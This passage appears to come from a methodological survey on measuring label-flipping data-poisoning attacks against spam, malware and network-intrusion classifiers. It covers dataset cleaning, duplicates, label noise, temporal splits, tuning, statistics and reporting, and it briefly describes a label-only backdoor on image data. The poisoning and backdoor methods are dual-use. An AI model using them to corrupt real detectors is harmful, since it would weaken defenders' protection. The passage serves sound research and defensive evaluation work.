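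EMBER2024 is the better choice for a 2026 study of Windows malware. Its training set of 2.6 million files is far too large for attacks that retrain the classifier thousands of times, but the experimenter can draw a few thousand files evenly from each week. For Android, two newer options are ELSA and LAMDA. ELSA, used in *Label-efficient Training Updates for Malware Detection over Time* (2026), has the same kinds of features as Drebin and nine benign apps for every malicious one. *LAMDA* (2025) is a benchmark for studying how Android malware changes over many years. Malicia, Drebin and the early EMBER versions are still useful for repeating old experiments.

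### Network traffic

Each row of CIC-IDS2017 and N-BaIoT summarises network traffic in numbers, such as packet lengths and timings. CIC-IDS2017 contains ordinary traffic and attacks. N-BaIoT contains traffic from internet-connected devices, some of it from the Mirai and BASHLITE botnets, which are networks of hijacked devices.

*Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (Nassiri, Challa and colleagues, November 2026) used both datasets to study large pretrained models that classify rows of a table by consulting labelled examples, without the usual training on them. CIC-IDS2017 is nine years old and Mirai is ten, so neither represents the attacks a network faces today. Both datasets are suitable for comparison with earlier papers, but claims about present threats need a recent recording, preferably from the kind of network the detector will protect.

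Nassiri and colleagues prepared the two datasets carefully, and each step prevents a particular fault:

1. They replaced infinite values with missing ones and dropped rows with missing values. Otherwise some classifiers fail, and others may learn an accident of the recording software. It is worth counting the dropped rows in each class, in case most belong to one.
2. They removed features that almost decided the class alone. A classifier can rely on such a feature and hardly use the rest.
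3. They removed exact duplicates before drawing the training and test rows, so that no test row had a copy in the training set.
4. They put the features on a common scale using only the labelled rows the model learns from. If the test rows helped to set the scale, information about them would leak into training.

The label flips come last. Flipping labels before removing duplicates could also give two copies of the same example different labels, so they may no longer count as duplicates.

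### Duplicates

In N-BaIoT, 722,725 of 1,772,641 rows, or 41%, were duplicates. The share of duplicates can be higher in Android data. It ranges from 27% to 85% in the seven datasets of Pontes and colleagues, and it is 52% in Drebin-215.

Many duplicates are different apps with the same feature values. Two versions of the AndroCrawl dataset describe the same 96,732 apps, one with 141 features and the other with 81. Duplicates make up 37% of the first version and 75% of the second, because some apps differed only in the features that were removed. The experimenter should therefore check for duplicates again after removing any features.

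Duplicates can blunt a flip attack. Suppose that m training rows are identical, all labelled malicious, and that the attacker flips k of them. If the SVM gives these rows a score f between −1 and 1, their total hinge loss is

$$(m-k)(1-f)+k(1+f)=m+(2k-m)f .$$

When k is less than half of m, the loss is lowest at f = 1, so an SVM that can fit these rows still classifies them as malicious. As with the campaign of 500 messages, the attacker has to flip more than half the copies to change the classification. If every case occurs five times and the attacker flips 10% of the labels at random, fewer than 1% of the cases get a false majority label. A damage curve for such data would make the classifier look much more robust than it is.

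Duplicate rows can also distort the comparison between attacks. Farthest-first gives identical rows the same rank, so it may use 20 flips on copies of one message. If there are 50 copies, the majority label stays correct and the flips are probably wasted. If there are 30, the majority label becomes false, and the classifier may get every copy in the test set wrong. Pontes and colleagues found that random flips sometimes improved the classifier's score on Adroit, the dataset with 85% duplicates. They tentatively attribute this to the duplicates and the imbalance between the classes.

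Copies that fall on both sides of the split cause a separate problem, because the test then partly measures how well the classifier has memorized its training labels, including the flipped ones. If a random split puts 80% of the rows in the training set, a test row with one copy has an 80% chance of having that copy in training, and a test row with two copies has a 96% chance of having at least one there. With this split, between 41% and 65% of the test rows from the original N-BaIoT data would have an exact copy in the training set. The share would be 65% if every repeated row occurred exactly twice, and 41% if a few rows occurred very many times.

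Whether to remove duplicates depends on the attack. An attacker who wants to hide a spam campaign relies on the copies, so the experimenter should keep them and split the data by date, which puts only the later copies in the test set. For an indiscriminate attack, it is better to remove the duplicates, or at least to keep all copies of a row on the same side of the split.

The search for duplicates should compare only features, so that it also finds rows with identical features but opposite labels. Any classifier must get some of these rows wrong. They also limit how well a defence could do, since nobody can tell from the features which label is false.

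### Features that give the class away

To find suspicious features, Nassiri and colleagues took up to 20,000 rows from each dataset and tried to classify them using one feature and one threshold at a time. They removed any feature that classified more than 97% of the rows correctly. Seven features of CIC-IDS2017 exceeded this limit, all of them measures of packet or segment size. Some are nearly the same measurement, such as the standard deviation of packet length and the variance, which is its square. In N-BaIoT, one timing feature classified 98.9% of the rows correctly, and no other exceeded 92%.

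Such a feature may be a shortcut, one that separates the classes in this dataset because of how the data was collected. A shortcut can make label flips look harmless. If packet length alone separates the classes by a wide gap, a few false labels inside each class will hardly move the boundary. The same number of flips might do far more harm on another network where packet length doesn't separate the classes.

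In *Beyond the TESSERACT*, Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025) trained a linear SVM with Drebin's features on benign Android apps from Google Play and malicious ones from other app markets. Its F1 score, which combines the share of malware it catches with the share of its alarms that are right, was 0.899 out of 1. The score fell to 0.082 when they tested the SVM on malicious apps from Google Play and benign ones from the other markets, because it had mostly learned to recognise the market. Chow and colleagues recommend taking both classes from the same market.

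TREC 2006c has the same weakness, since its labels follow the source of the messages. Cormack found it much easier to filter than the other collections, and the different sources may be the reason. The best filter ranked a random legitimate message as more spam-like than a random spam message 0.003% of the time, compared with 0.054% for the best filter on the English collection of the same year. For the English collection, the organisers altered each spam message to look as if it had gone to the same recipient and server as a legitimate one, at about the same time.

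Spambase contains shortcuts too. The UCI page warns that the word "george" and the area code 650 indicate legitimate mail, because that mail came from particular people's files. The columns for "hp" and "hpl" look like similar clues. An experimenter who wants results that apply to spam filters in general should remove all these columns.

The 97% rule depends on the class balance. If only 2% of the rows are attacks, always answering "harmless" is right 98% of the time, so the rule rejects every feature. Averaging the accuracy on the two classes avoids this. The rule also tests features one at a time, so it can miss pairs that together reveal the class. After the removals, Nassiri and colleagues' three models still classified both datasets almost perfectly.

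A feature may strongly predict the label for a legitimate reason, since some attacks do produce unusually long packets. If it is unclear why a feature is so predictive, it is best to run the flip experiment with and without it and report both results.

### Labels that were wrong before the attack

Label-flipping experiments usually assume that the supplied labels are correct, and Pontes and colleagues state this assumption explicitly. For malware, the assumption is doubtful even before anyone tries to manipulate the labels, because most of them come from antivirus programs.

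VirusTotal reports what each antivirus program found but, as *Maat* (2020) points out, doesn't itself call a file malicious or benign. Researchers label a file malicious if enough programs detect it, and they often choose the threshold, such as four detections, by intuition. Zhu, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines*, surveyed 115 papers that use VirusTotal and collected its daily results for more than 14,000 files. They note that the programs often disagree.

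EMBER2024's makers waited at least 30 days for antivirus companies to update their products. They then labelled a file benign if no product detected it, labelled it malicious if at least five products with no known business or data-sharing ties between them did, and discarded the rest. This probably removes many wrong labels, but it also removes the difficult files. Chow and colleagues found that requiring four detections excludes over 56% of the apps flagged at least once in AndroZoo, a large Android archive. They recommend a threshold of two so that the data resemble the real population. *LAMDA*, however, reports considerable overlap between the malicious and benign groups at thresholds of four to six. If the threshold is strict, a label-flipping experiment measures damage to a classifier of fairly obvious malware.

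Bai and colleagues measured the error in antivirus-based family labels using 8,172 malicious Android apps whose families security experts had named in published reports. They compared the experts' labels with those from two tools that combine antivirus results. For 25.38% of the apps that both tools labelled, the tools agreed with each other but contradicted the experts. Classifiers trained on the experts' labels were over 96% accurate, but those trained on the antivirus labels were only about 60% accurate when tested against the experts' labels. An earlier re-scan of the Drebin dataset had changed about 19% of its family labels.

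These are errors in family names, and some may be different names for the same group of apps. A program can have the wrong family name and still be correctly labelled malicious, so the 25% figure doesn't estimate the errors in EMBER2024's two classes. It does show that agreement between antivirus-based tools doesn't prove a label is correct.

Labels from other sources also contain errors. *Identifying Suspected Mislabeled Apps in Google Play Application Removal Prediction* (2026) studies apps labelled by whether Google removed them from its store. The paper states that it measures accuracy against labels known to contain errors. Antivirus results can't settle which labels are wrong, because Google also removes apps for violations that no antivirus program would flag.

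For these reasons the starting point of a damage curve is zero added flips, which is different from zero wrong labels. Let $\varepsilon_0$ be the unknown share of labels that were already wrong and ρ the share that the experimenter flips. Flipping a wrong label corrects it, so after random flips the expected share of wrong labels is

$$\varepsilon_0(1-\rho)+\rho(1-\varepsilon_0)=\varepsilon_0+\rho-2\varepsilon_0\rho .$$

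If 5% of the labels are already wrong and the experimenter flips 10% of all labels at random, 14% end up wrong. If the experimenter instead chooses which labels to flip, the total could be anywhere from 5% to 15%. A paper should therefore say "10% of the supplied labels flipped" rather than "10% label noise".

The paper should also estimate $\varepsilon_0$ if possible. If an analyst checks 200 randomly chosen training files by hand and finds 6 wrong labels, the estimate is 3%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1% to 6%. The paper can report this estimate alongside the budget, the source of the labels and the threshold.

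Errors in the test labels affect the measured damage. If a share δ of them is wrong by chance, a classifier with a true error of E has a measured error of

$$\delta+(1-2\delta)E .$$

With δ = 5%, a rise in measured error from 8% to 17% corresponds to a rise in true error from about 3.3% to 13.3%. Dividing the measured damage of 9 points by 1 − 2δ gives the true damage of 10 points. This correction fails if the classifier has learned the antivirus programs' mistakes, because its wrong answers then match wrong test labels and count as correct.

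Checking some test files by hand is safer, and the experimenter needs to check only those on which the clean and tainted classifiers disagree, because only these files make their error rates differ. If the classifiers disagree on 300 of 10,000 test files, checking those 300 is enough to measure the damage on that test set, provided the analyst labels them correctly.

### Splitting by date

A random split lets the classifier train on files that appeared after some of the test files, possibly including later variants of the malware it is supposed to detect as new. *AsmRAG* (2026) divided its test files into four equal groups by date, from June 2023 to December 2024. The EMBER-based classifier's F1 score fell from 0.948 on the earliest group to 0.905 on the latest. *EXE-Bench* splits its EMBER files at random, so it can't measure such a decline on them.

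EMBER2024 comes split by date, with 52 weeks for training and the next 12 for testing. *Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage* (2026) uses this split unchanged. In a flip experiment, any validation data the attacker uses must also predate the test period. The experimenter should compare the clean and tainted classifiers on the same weeks, because otherwise errors caused by new malware could look like damage from the attack.

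A single train-test split can give an unusually good result by chance. Chow and colleagues trained the linear SVM on one year of Android apps and tested it on the next, for four pairs of years. On one dataset, its average F1 score over the test year ranged from 0.63 to 0.80. They recommend reporting the mean and standard deviation over several such pairs, and it makes sense to report the damage from label flips the same way.

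A Windows program contains a compile date, but that date may be wrong. In *Trouble With Time*, Raff and Kapoor (2026) compared compile dates with the dates on which files first reached VirusTotal. The two dates were within 30 days of each other for only 22% of EMBER2024's Windows test files, and the median gap was over seven years. Raff and Kapoor also trained models to estimate the first-seen date or put the files in order, but none produced a useful order. A study of Windows malware should therefore use the first-seen dates that EMBER2024 supplies, even though a file may have circulated for some time before anyone submitted it.

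Chow and colleagues recommend dating Android apps by when they were uploaded to the market, because VirusTotal's dates matched Google Play's poorly. A dataset's stated collection date can also be unreliable. *EXE-Bench* found that 45% of the programs it considered in a second dataset first reached VirusTotal after the dataset's maker said they were collected.

EMBER2024's test period starts the day after its training period ends, but its labels come from antivirus results that the makers retrieved at least 90 days after each file first appeared. This split is unrealistic because a defender training a classifier on that day wouldn't yet have the final labels for the most recent files. Leaving out the last 13 weeks of training data fixes this, though the classifier then learns from somewhat older data.

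### Class balance

Half of the files in EMBER2024 are malicious, and Nassiri and colleagues also drew equal numbers from each class. Chow and colleagues treat 10% malware as realistic for Android. Equal classes make training easier, but they change what an error rate means. Joyce and colleagues' classifier catches 94.48% of malware when it wrongly flags 1% of benign files. Here is what those two rates would mean for 10,000 files:

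| Share of malware | Malicious files caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,724 | 50 | 99% |
| 10% | 945 | 90 | 91% |
| 1% | 94 | 99 | 49% |

The experimenter doesn't need a new test set to correct for this. If π is the real share of malicious cases, the overall error is

$$E=\pi\times\text{false negative rate}+(1-\pi)\times\text{false positive rate}.$$

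Suppose an attack raises the false negative rate from 5% to 25% and leaves the false positive rate at 1%. The overall error rises from 3% to 13% if the classes are equal in size, but only from 1.4% to 3.4% if 10% of the samples are malicious. In both cases, the classifier now misses 25% of the malware.

No such formula can correct for a balanced training set, because the balance affects the classifier itself and the meaning of the budget. By the earlier threshold calculation, flipping 5% of all labels from malware to benign stops an ideal learner from detecting any malware if malware makes up 10% of the data, but only raises its detection threshold from 0.5 to 0.56 if the classes are equal in size. A balanced training set can therefore make a one-way attack look much weaker than it would be in practice.

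*Label-efficient Training Updates for Malware Detection over Time* notes that the share of malware in the original EMBER data varies from month to month, so the overall error can rise or fall even if the error rates on malicious and benign files stay the same. EMBER2024 avoids this by including the same number of malicious and benign files of each type every week.

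## Running the test and measuring the damage

Two teams can run the same attack on the same cleaned data and report quite different damage, because they split the data, tuned the classifier or averaged the runs differently. Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020), in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, found that poisoning and backdoor attacks are highly sensitive to such differences in the test setup, and they built a standard benchmark for comparing them. For a label-flipping experiment, a sound protocol has six steps:

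1. Split the data into a training set, a validation set on which the attacker may optimise, and a test set that nobody uses until step 5.
2. Tune the classifier's settings, such as C and the kernel, and record which labels the tuning relied on.
3. Flip training labels at each budget, using every attack under study and also random flips.
4. Retrain the classifier from scratch on each tainted training set.
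5. Test the clean and tainted classifiers on the same test cases, and save every prediction.
6. Repeat all of this on fresh splits with new random seeds.

Each step has a common fault, and most of the faults leave a trace that a careful reader can look for.

### Splitting: flips chosen on the test data

Biggio and colleagues split their data properly when they tested a poisoning attack on handwritten digits. They trained the SVM on 100 images, let the attacker optimise on 500 others, and measured the damage on a separate test set of about 2,000 images per digit. The error was generally higher on the attacker's 500 images than on the test set. Biggio and colleagues attributed this to the smaller sample, but a small sample alone makes an error rate noisier but doesn't raise it on average. More likely, the attacker had pushed up the error on those particular images, which is easier when there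 are few of them.

The 2011 paper by Biggio, Nelson and Laskov is unclear about how it chooses among candidate sets of flips. The text uses the error on the testing data, while the pseudocode uses the error on the training data. If their code followed the text, the published error rates are probably somewhat too high.

Suppose an attacker compares 200 sets of flips that all cause a true error of 20%. On 500 test cases, each measured error has a standard error of 1.8 percentage points. If the 200 measurements were independent, the highest would be about 25%, and the experimenter would overstate the damage by about five points. In practice the inflation is smaller, because classifiers trained on nearly the same labels make many of the same mistakes. Measuring the chosen flips on new cases reveals the inflation, because the error drops.

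### Tuning: settings fixed before the attack

In their tests on real data, Xiao and colleagues tried 18 values of C and 13 of γ and used five-fold cross-validation to choose the best. This splits the data into five parts and tests a classifier on each part after training it on the other four. They describe no further tuning after flipping the labels. A real defender has only the tainted labels and would tune on those.

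Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2023), in *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning*, measured how much this matters. They trained logistic regression (a linear classifier) and small neural networks to tell two kinds of image apart. Their attacker could replace up to 35% of the 5,000 training images with mislabelled ones whose pixels the attacker had also optimised. The setting was the regularisation parameter λ, which has the opposite effect to C, so a large λ keeps the classifier from fitting the training labels too closely.

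When Carnerero-Cano and colleagues chose λ on clean data and kept it fixed, the error of logistic regression rose steeply with the attacker's budget. When they chose λ again at each budget, using 500 or 1,000 images with trusted labels, the error rose only moderately, and the best λ grew as the attacker added more bad data. A very large fixed λ also limited the damage, but it made the classifier worse when there was no attack. They conclude that experiments with fixed settings make classifiers look more fragile than they are.

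That conclusion depends on the trusted images, because retuning without them can make the classifier less accurate. Suppose a defender tunes on 100 labels, 10 of which the attacker has flipped. With one value of C, the classifier classifies those 10 correctly and makes 4 mistakes elsewhere, so its true error is 4%, but it disagrees with 14 of the labels. With another value, it reproduces all 10 false labels and makes 3 mistakes elsewhere. Its true error is 13%, but the defender picks it because it disagrees with only 3 labels. This is less likely with random flips, because a classifier can't predict which held-out labels are false, whereas chosen flips often form a pattern it can learn.

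An experimenter should report the damage both with the settings fixed and with them retuned on tainted labels. A trusted set should be added only if the real defender would have one. If the two figures differ clearly at the largest budget, the fixed settings were distorting the result.

The attacker should also know that the defender retunes. Flips designed to damage an SVM with C = 1 may do little to one with C = 0.01, so a defender who retunes can look robust merely because the attacker prepared for the wrong classifier. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues build the choice of λ into the attacker's optimisation. An attacker who searches by trial and retraining can do the equivalent by retuning in every trial, but with Xiao and colleagues' grid and five folds, each trial then takes 90 trainings for the linear kernel and 1,170 for the RBF kernel. A faster compromise is to prepare flips against three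 or four values of C, retune the classifier on each tainted set, and keep the set that does the most harm on the attacker's validation data.

### Flipping and retraining: misleading baselines and silent bugs

In their synthetic tests, Xiao and colleagues used the worst of ten random draws as the baseline, which overstates the effect of honest mistakes. The worst draw also keeps getting worse as the experimenter makes more draws, while the average settles down, so it is best to report both, with the number of draws. Xiao and colleagues don't say how they picked the worst draw. If they used the test error, the baseline has the selection fault described above.

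Bugs in the flipping and retraining code can look like results. Three checks catch most of them:

- Run the whole program with a budget of zero. An SVM should reproduce the clean error exactly.
- Compare the clean and tainted training files. They should differ in at most L labels and in no features.
- Train the final classifier on whole labels, not on the fractional ones that alfa-cr uses during its search.

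Two neural networks trained on identical labels differ slightly if their random seeds differ, so the clean and tainted networks also need the same number of seeds. An experimenter who trains the clean network once and the tainted one ten times may mistake an unusually good clean run for damage.

### Repeating: the best run reported as the typical one

Biggio and colleagues report two experiments with their attack on digits, and the attacker needed about five times as much poisoned data in the second to cause the same error. In the first, they added one mislabelled, optimised image to 100 training images. They ran the attack five times from different starting points and kept the most damaging result, and the error rose from 2–5% to 15–20%. In the second, they averaged over several random splits and ran the attack only once on each. The attacker then had to control 4–6% of the training data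 to reach the same error. They explain the difference, but a reader who saw only the first experiment would think that one image normally does this much harm.

Within each split, the experimenter should keep the restart that causes the most error on the attacker's own validation data, then average the results over the splits. A real attacker could choose among restarts this way, but couldn't choose which emails the provider collected.

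### Sampling error

If a classifier's true error rate is E, the rate measured on m independent test cases has a standard error of

$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{E(1-E)}{m}} .$$

Xiao and colleagues used 500 test cases for each real dataset. If the measured error rate is 30%, its standard error is about 2 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from 26% to 34%.

| Test cases | Standard error at 5% error | Standard error at 30% error |
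|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.2 points | 4.6 points |
| 500 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 2,000 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 10,000 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

For a false negative rate, m counts only the malicious cases. If 10% of 500 test emails are spam, a false negative rate of 30% is calculated from 50 emails and has a standard error of 6.5 percentage points.

The formula assumes independent cases, and spam campaigns and malware families break that assumption. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* deals with the same problem in tests of language models, where several questions may concern one passage of text. If $s_{i,c}$ is the score of case i in group c (1 for a mistake, 0 otherwise) and $\bar s$ is the average score, the corrected standard error in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) is

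$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{clustered}}=\Bigl(\mathrm{SE}^2+\frac{1}{m^2}\sum_c\sum_i\sum_{j\ne i}(s_{i,c}-\bar s)(s_{j,c}-\bar s)\Bigr)^{1/2}.$$

Suppose the 500 test emails are 50 campaigns of 10 nearly identical messages, and the filter always gets a whole campaign right or a whole campaign wrong. At 30% error, the corrected standard error is 6.5 percentage points instead of 2, the same as for 50 independent emails. If mistakes within a campaign are unrelated, the correction is close to zero and the simple formula holds.

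### Paired comparisons

Damage is a difference between two error rates, and the experimenter can measure it more precisely than either rate because both classifiers face the same test cases. For each case, let d be 1 if only the tainted classifier gets it wrong, −1 if only the clean one does, and 0 if they agree. The damage is the average of d. In the form that *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) gives for two models on the same questions, its standard error is

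$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{paired}}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{m}(d_i-\bar d)^2} .$$

Suppose that on the same 500 cases the clean classifier makes 50 mistakes and the tainted one makes 70, so the damage is 4 points. If they had been tested on separate sets of 500 cases, the standard error of the difference would be 2.05 points. The damage would then be 1.95 standard errors from zero, just short of the usual cutoff of 1.96. But suppose the saved predictions show that only the tainted classifier got 25 of the cases wrong and only the clean one got 5 wrong. The paired standard error is 1.08 points, which puts the damage 3.7 standard errors from zero, and chance would produce a difference that large about once in 5,000 tries. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends pairing as a general rule because it takes no extra effort, but it is possible only if the experimenter saved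 the individual predictions and not just the two totals.

The same method can compare two attacks, but it accounts only for chance variation in the choice of test cases. Another training set might have given the attacker better or worse labels to flip, and measuring that effect requires repeating the experiment with different training sets.

If an experimenter splits Spambase's 4,601 emails in ten different ways, the ten results aren't independent, because every split reuses the same emails. With 1,000 splits, the standard error of the average would shrink almost to nothing without any new emails. *Agents' Last Doubt* (2026), a study of AI agents that use software tools, repeatedly splits a fixed pool of tasks and interprets the resulting standard errors only as sensitivity to the split. To estimate uncertainty about new tasks, it resamples whole families of related tasks. A spam experiment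 could similarly resample whole spam campaigns.

Error bars need a label because researchers draw them in different ways. Xiao and colleagues draw theirs half a standard deviation long on each side, to keep the graphs readable. With five runs, that is close to one standard error. A 95% interval would be about two and a half times as long, even if the runs were independent. Two attacks may therefore cause the same error even if their bars just miss overlapping.

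### Which error rate to report

The test error is the natural measure for an indiscriminate attack, but there is more than one way to express a change in it. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) reports the following accuracies on handwritten digits with 5% of the labels flipped, here converted to error rates:

| Classifier | Error before | Error after | Increase in points | Relative increase |
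|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | 16.0% | 18.75% | 2.75 | 17% |
| Logistic regression | 9.95% | 12.35% | 2.40 | 24% |
| Random forest | 5.25% | 5.80% | 0.55 | 10% |

The linear SVM's error increases most in percentage points, while logistic regression's increases most relative to its starting error. The random forest, which combines many decision trees, has the smallest increase on both measures. A paper that reports the error before and after the attack lets readers calculate either measure.

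The same study also reports macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores of all the classes. Because macro-F1 fell about as much as accuracy, the study concludes that the flips did broad damage rather than hurting just a few classes. That doesn't follow when the classes are about equal in size, as they are here. Take ten equal classes, each with 90% of its cases classified correctly and an F1 score of 0.9. If an attack causes a further 24% of the cases in one class to be misclassified as one other class and changes nothing else, accuracy falls by 0.024 and macro-F1 by 0.025. The reported falls for logistic regression are 0.0240 and 0.0244. The damage may well have been broad, but showing that would require separate error rates for each class.

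The two basic error rates for security data are the false negative rate and the false positive rate. Nassiri and colleagues relabelled malicious rows as benign but judged the attack by overall accuracy, although one-way flips tend to move the two rates in opposite directions. Suppose half the test cases are malicious and an attack raises the false negative rate from 5% to 15% while lowering the false positive rate from 10% to 2%. The detector then misses three times as much malware, but overall error rises only from 7.5% to 8.5%.

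Some of that change may be easy to reverse. A classifier such as an SVM produces a score, and the defender can raise or lower the threshold at which it flags an input. To check whether the attack only shifted the threshold or made the classifier worse at telling the classes apart, the experimenter can set both classifiers to the same false positive rate and compare their false negative rates. Biggio and colleagues did this for detectors of malicious PDF files, at a false positive rate of 0.5%.

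The earlier calculation for one-way random flips is an extreme case. When the attacker flips half the spam labels, an ideal learner's estimate for each message falls from p to p/2. At the usual threshold of one half, the filter catches nothing. But the order of the messages hasn't changed, so at a fixed false positive rate the filter catches as much spam as before. Reporting only one of these results would make the filter look either destroyed or unharmed. Both results belong in the paper, because the difference between them is the damage that a new threshold would repair.

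Setting that threshold requires many harmless cases with correct labels. Each of Biggio and colleagues' test sets had 500 files, about 250 of them harmless, so a 0.5% false alarm rate corresponds to just over one file. The threshold in each split therefore depended on the one or two harmless files with the highest scores, though averaging over five splits helps a little. With 20,000 harmless cases, a 0.5% rate is about 100 false alarms, and its standard error is about 0.05 percentage points.

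The labels used to set the threshold matter because a defender might set it on data with flipped labels. If 1% of the emails labelled legitimate are really spam with very high scores, a filter allowed to block only 0.5% of "legitimate" mail has to let half of that spam through. The experiment should set the threshold with whichever labels the defender would have.

### Damage curves

A damage curve shows the error at every budget tested, starting from zero flips. If two classifiers' curves cross, one is more robust to small attacks and the other to large ones, so no single number can rank them.

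Carnerero-Cano and colleagues built their curves in batches. They optimised 350 bad examples, held them fixed, and then added the next 350, up to 1,750. This saves computing, but the examples chosen for a small budget stay in place at larger budgets, where a fresh search might have found better ones. The curve may therefore understate the damage an attacker could do at larger budgets.

Averaging error curves over several splits can make a sudden jump look gradual. Suppose that in each of ten splits the error jumps from 10% to 40% at some critical number of flips, and that this number differs from split to split. The average error then climbs in ten steps of 3 percentage points, which looks like a gradual rise even though every classifier's error jumped at once. Drawing the ten separate curves faintly behind the average makes the jumps visible.

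The random baseline belongs on the same graph. At each budget, the gap between the attack and the average of the random draws measures what the attacker gained by choosing:

$$G(L)=E_{\text{attack}}(L)-\overline{E}_{\text{random}}(L).$$

If the error rate is 5% after training on clean labels, 7% after random flips and 19% after the attack, the attack adds 14 points of error. Random flips alone would add 2 of those points, and the other 12 come from the attacker's choice of which labels to flip. The gap between the attack and random flips shrinks at very large budgets, because randomly flipping half the labels also leaves the classifier guessing, so a small gap there doesn't mean the attack is weak.

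It is also possible to read the curve the other way and ask how many flips the attacker needs for a stated harm h, such as a test error of 20%:

$$L^*(h)=\min\{L:\;E_{\text{attack}}(L)\ge h\}.$$

This number is often more useful to a defender than an error rate, because the defender can compare it with the number of accounts an attacker could plausibly control. An attack gives an upper bound on this number, rather than the lower bound it gives on worst-case error. If an attack reaches the stated harm with 12 flips, the smallest sufficient number is at most 12, and a better attack might need only 5.

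The experimenter should state the level of harm before seeing the results, as *Agents' Last Doubt* did with its evaluation thresholds, to avoid the temptation to pick a level that the attack happens to reach quickly. Because a noisy curve can reach 20% too early by chance, it is better to find the crossing on validation data and then check that budget on the test set. If some splits never reach the stated harm, the average budget is undefined, but the median still works as long as fewer than half of the splits fail.

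### How accuracy can hide a targeted attack

Dahme (2025), in *Poisoned Acoustics*, trained a small neural network to recognise vehicles by sound, using about 9,600 recordings from intersections in Melbourne. Cars make up 84.4% of the recordings, trucks 2.7%, and four other classes the rest. The attacker relabels randomly chosen trucks in the training set as cars. With 48 flips, or 0.5% of the recordings, the network classified an average of 95.7% of the test trucks as cars over three seeds. Its overall accuracy was 87.6%, the same as without the attack.

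Accuracy can't show much here because trucks are rare. If class c makes up a share $\beta_c$ of the test set and the classifier gets a share $r_c$ of it right, then

$$\text{accuracy}=\sum_c \beta_c\,r_c .$$

An attack that affects only class t lowers accuracy by $\beta_t$ times the fall in $r_t$, and $r_t$ can't fall by more than 1. So the loss of accuracy is at most $\beta_t$, or 2.7 points for the trucks. Dahme writes that this limit holds for any architecture and any attack method. It holds for the errors on trucks, but an attack that also caused errors on other classes could lower accuracy by more.

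The attack flipped 48 labels. That is only 0.5% of the labels, but it is 26% of the training set's trucks, which numbered about 182, and 18% of all the trucks in the data. Dahme also lists a result for 192 flips, which is more than the number of training trucks, so at least one of those counts must be wrong. The test set was also small. Dahme gives a success rate of 94.87% in a related experiment, which is 37 out of 39, and the other averages also fit a test set with 39 trucks. Each truck would then account for 2.6 percentage points of the success rate.

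If the clean network had recognised all 39 trucks in the test set, losing 96% of them should have lowered accuracy by 2.6 points, or about 37 recordings, but the table shows accuracy unchanged. Either the tainted network happened to gain about as many correct answers on other vehicles, or the clean network recognised few trucks in the first place. Dahme reports that the clean network classified almost no trucks as cars, but it may have classified them as buses or trams, and the paper doesn't give the share of trucks it got right. A network that always answered "car" would score 84.4%, so the clean network could have scored 87.6% while being poor at several of the rare classes.

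The threshold calculation for one-way flips supports the same conclusion. With 26% of the truck labels flipped, an ideal learner choosing between truck and car would still answer "truck" whenever the true probability exceeded 68%. A network that misclassifies nearly every truck after such an attack was probably already unsure about trucks, or had too few examples to learn them well. Dahme acknowledges that the small number of trucks partly explains the high success rate.

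The experiment shows that after 48 flips the network was useless for finding trucks and that its accuracy didn't reveal this, but it doesn't show how much of the failure the flips caused. A confusion matrix counts how many cases of each class the classifier assigned to every other class. Dahme could have settled the question by publishing one for the clean network as well as the tainted one.

A backdoor planted by flipping labels alone is even harder to notice, because the errors appear only when the attacker adds the trigger. In *Label Poisoning is All You Need*, Jha, Hayase and Oh (2023) flipped 1,000 of the 50,000 training labels in CIFAR-10. The resulting model classified 99.4% of the test images with the trigger as the attacker intended, while its accuracy on ordinary images fell by only 1.8 percentage points.

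### What to report

A reader needs the following details to judge an attack experiment or repeat it:

- **Attacker:** the aim, the knowledge, the labels within reach and the permitted direction of the flips.
- **Budget:** L and n as numbers, and L as a share of each class it affects.
- **Data:** the source, how the experimenter cleaned it, the size of each split and the number of test cases in each class.
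- **Selection:** the data used to choose the flips, the number of restarts and the number of trainings each attack used.
- **Tuning:** the values tried, the labels used to choose among them, and the damage with and without retuning after the flips.
- **Baseline:** the average and the worst of a stated number of random draws, with flips in the same direction as the attacker's.
- **Results:** the error, false negative rate and false positive rate at every budget including zero, both at the usual threshold and at a fixed false positive rate.
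- **Targeted attacks:** the success rate on the chosen cases and the confusion matrices of the clean and tainted classifiers.
- **Uncertainty:** paired standard errors, corrected for campaigns or families, the number of splits and seeds, and what the error bars mean.
- **Defence:** if the experiment tests one, the damage with and without it, and whether the attacker knew about it.
- **Files:** the code, the list of flipped examples and every saved prediction, so that others can calculate measures the paper left out.

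## Results on real datasets

Researchers ran most of these experiments between 2011 and 2023, on SVMs, decision trees, naive Bayes filters and small neural networks. Among attacks that only flipped labels, the most harmful came from attackers who had full knowledge and only a few hundred labels to search. Experiments on larger sets of malware and network traffic have mostly used random flips or simple rules. Their results range from almost no damage to detectors that miss half the malware, partly because researchers counted flips and errors differently.

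### General benchmarks

Xiao and colleagues drew 500 training examples from each of five public datasets (dna, acoustic, ijcnn1, seismic and splice), which had 23 to 124 features. With 100 flips, or 20% of the labels, the four search methods (alfa, alfa-cr, alfa-tilt and correlated clusters) raised the SVMs' test error close to 50% on most of the five datasets. Random, nearest-first and farthest-first flips barely raised it to 30%. The 2011 paper by Biggio, Nelson and Laskov had also used small datasets, seven in total.

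All seven attacks flipped the same number of labels in the same data, so the gap of about 20 points is what the attacker gained by searching for which labels to flip. This is the best evidence from real data that chosen flips do much more harm than careless labelling. The result applies to an attacker who can change any label and test the attack on the exact training set, and it doesn't show whether flipping 20% of 50,000 labels would do as much harm.

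An error of 50% amounts to guessing only if the two classes are equally common, and Xiao and colleagues don't give the share of each class. If one class made up 80% of a test set, a classifier that always named that class would have an error of 20%. A tainted SVM with 50% error would do much worse than that classifier.

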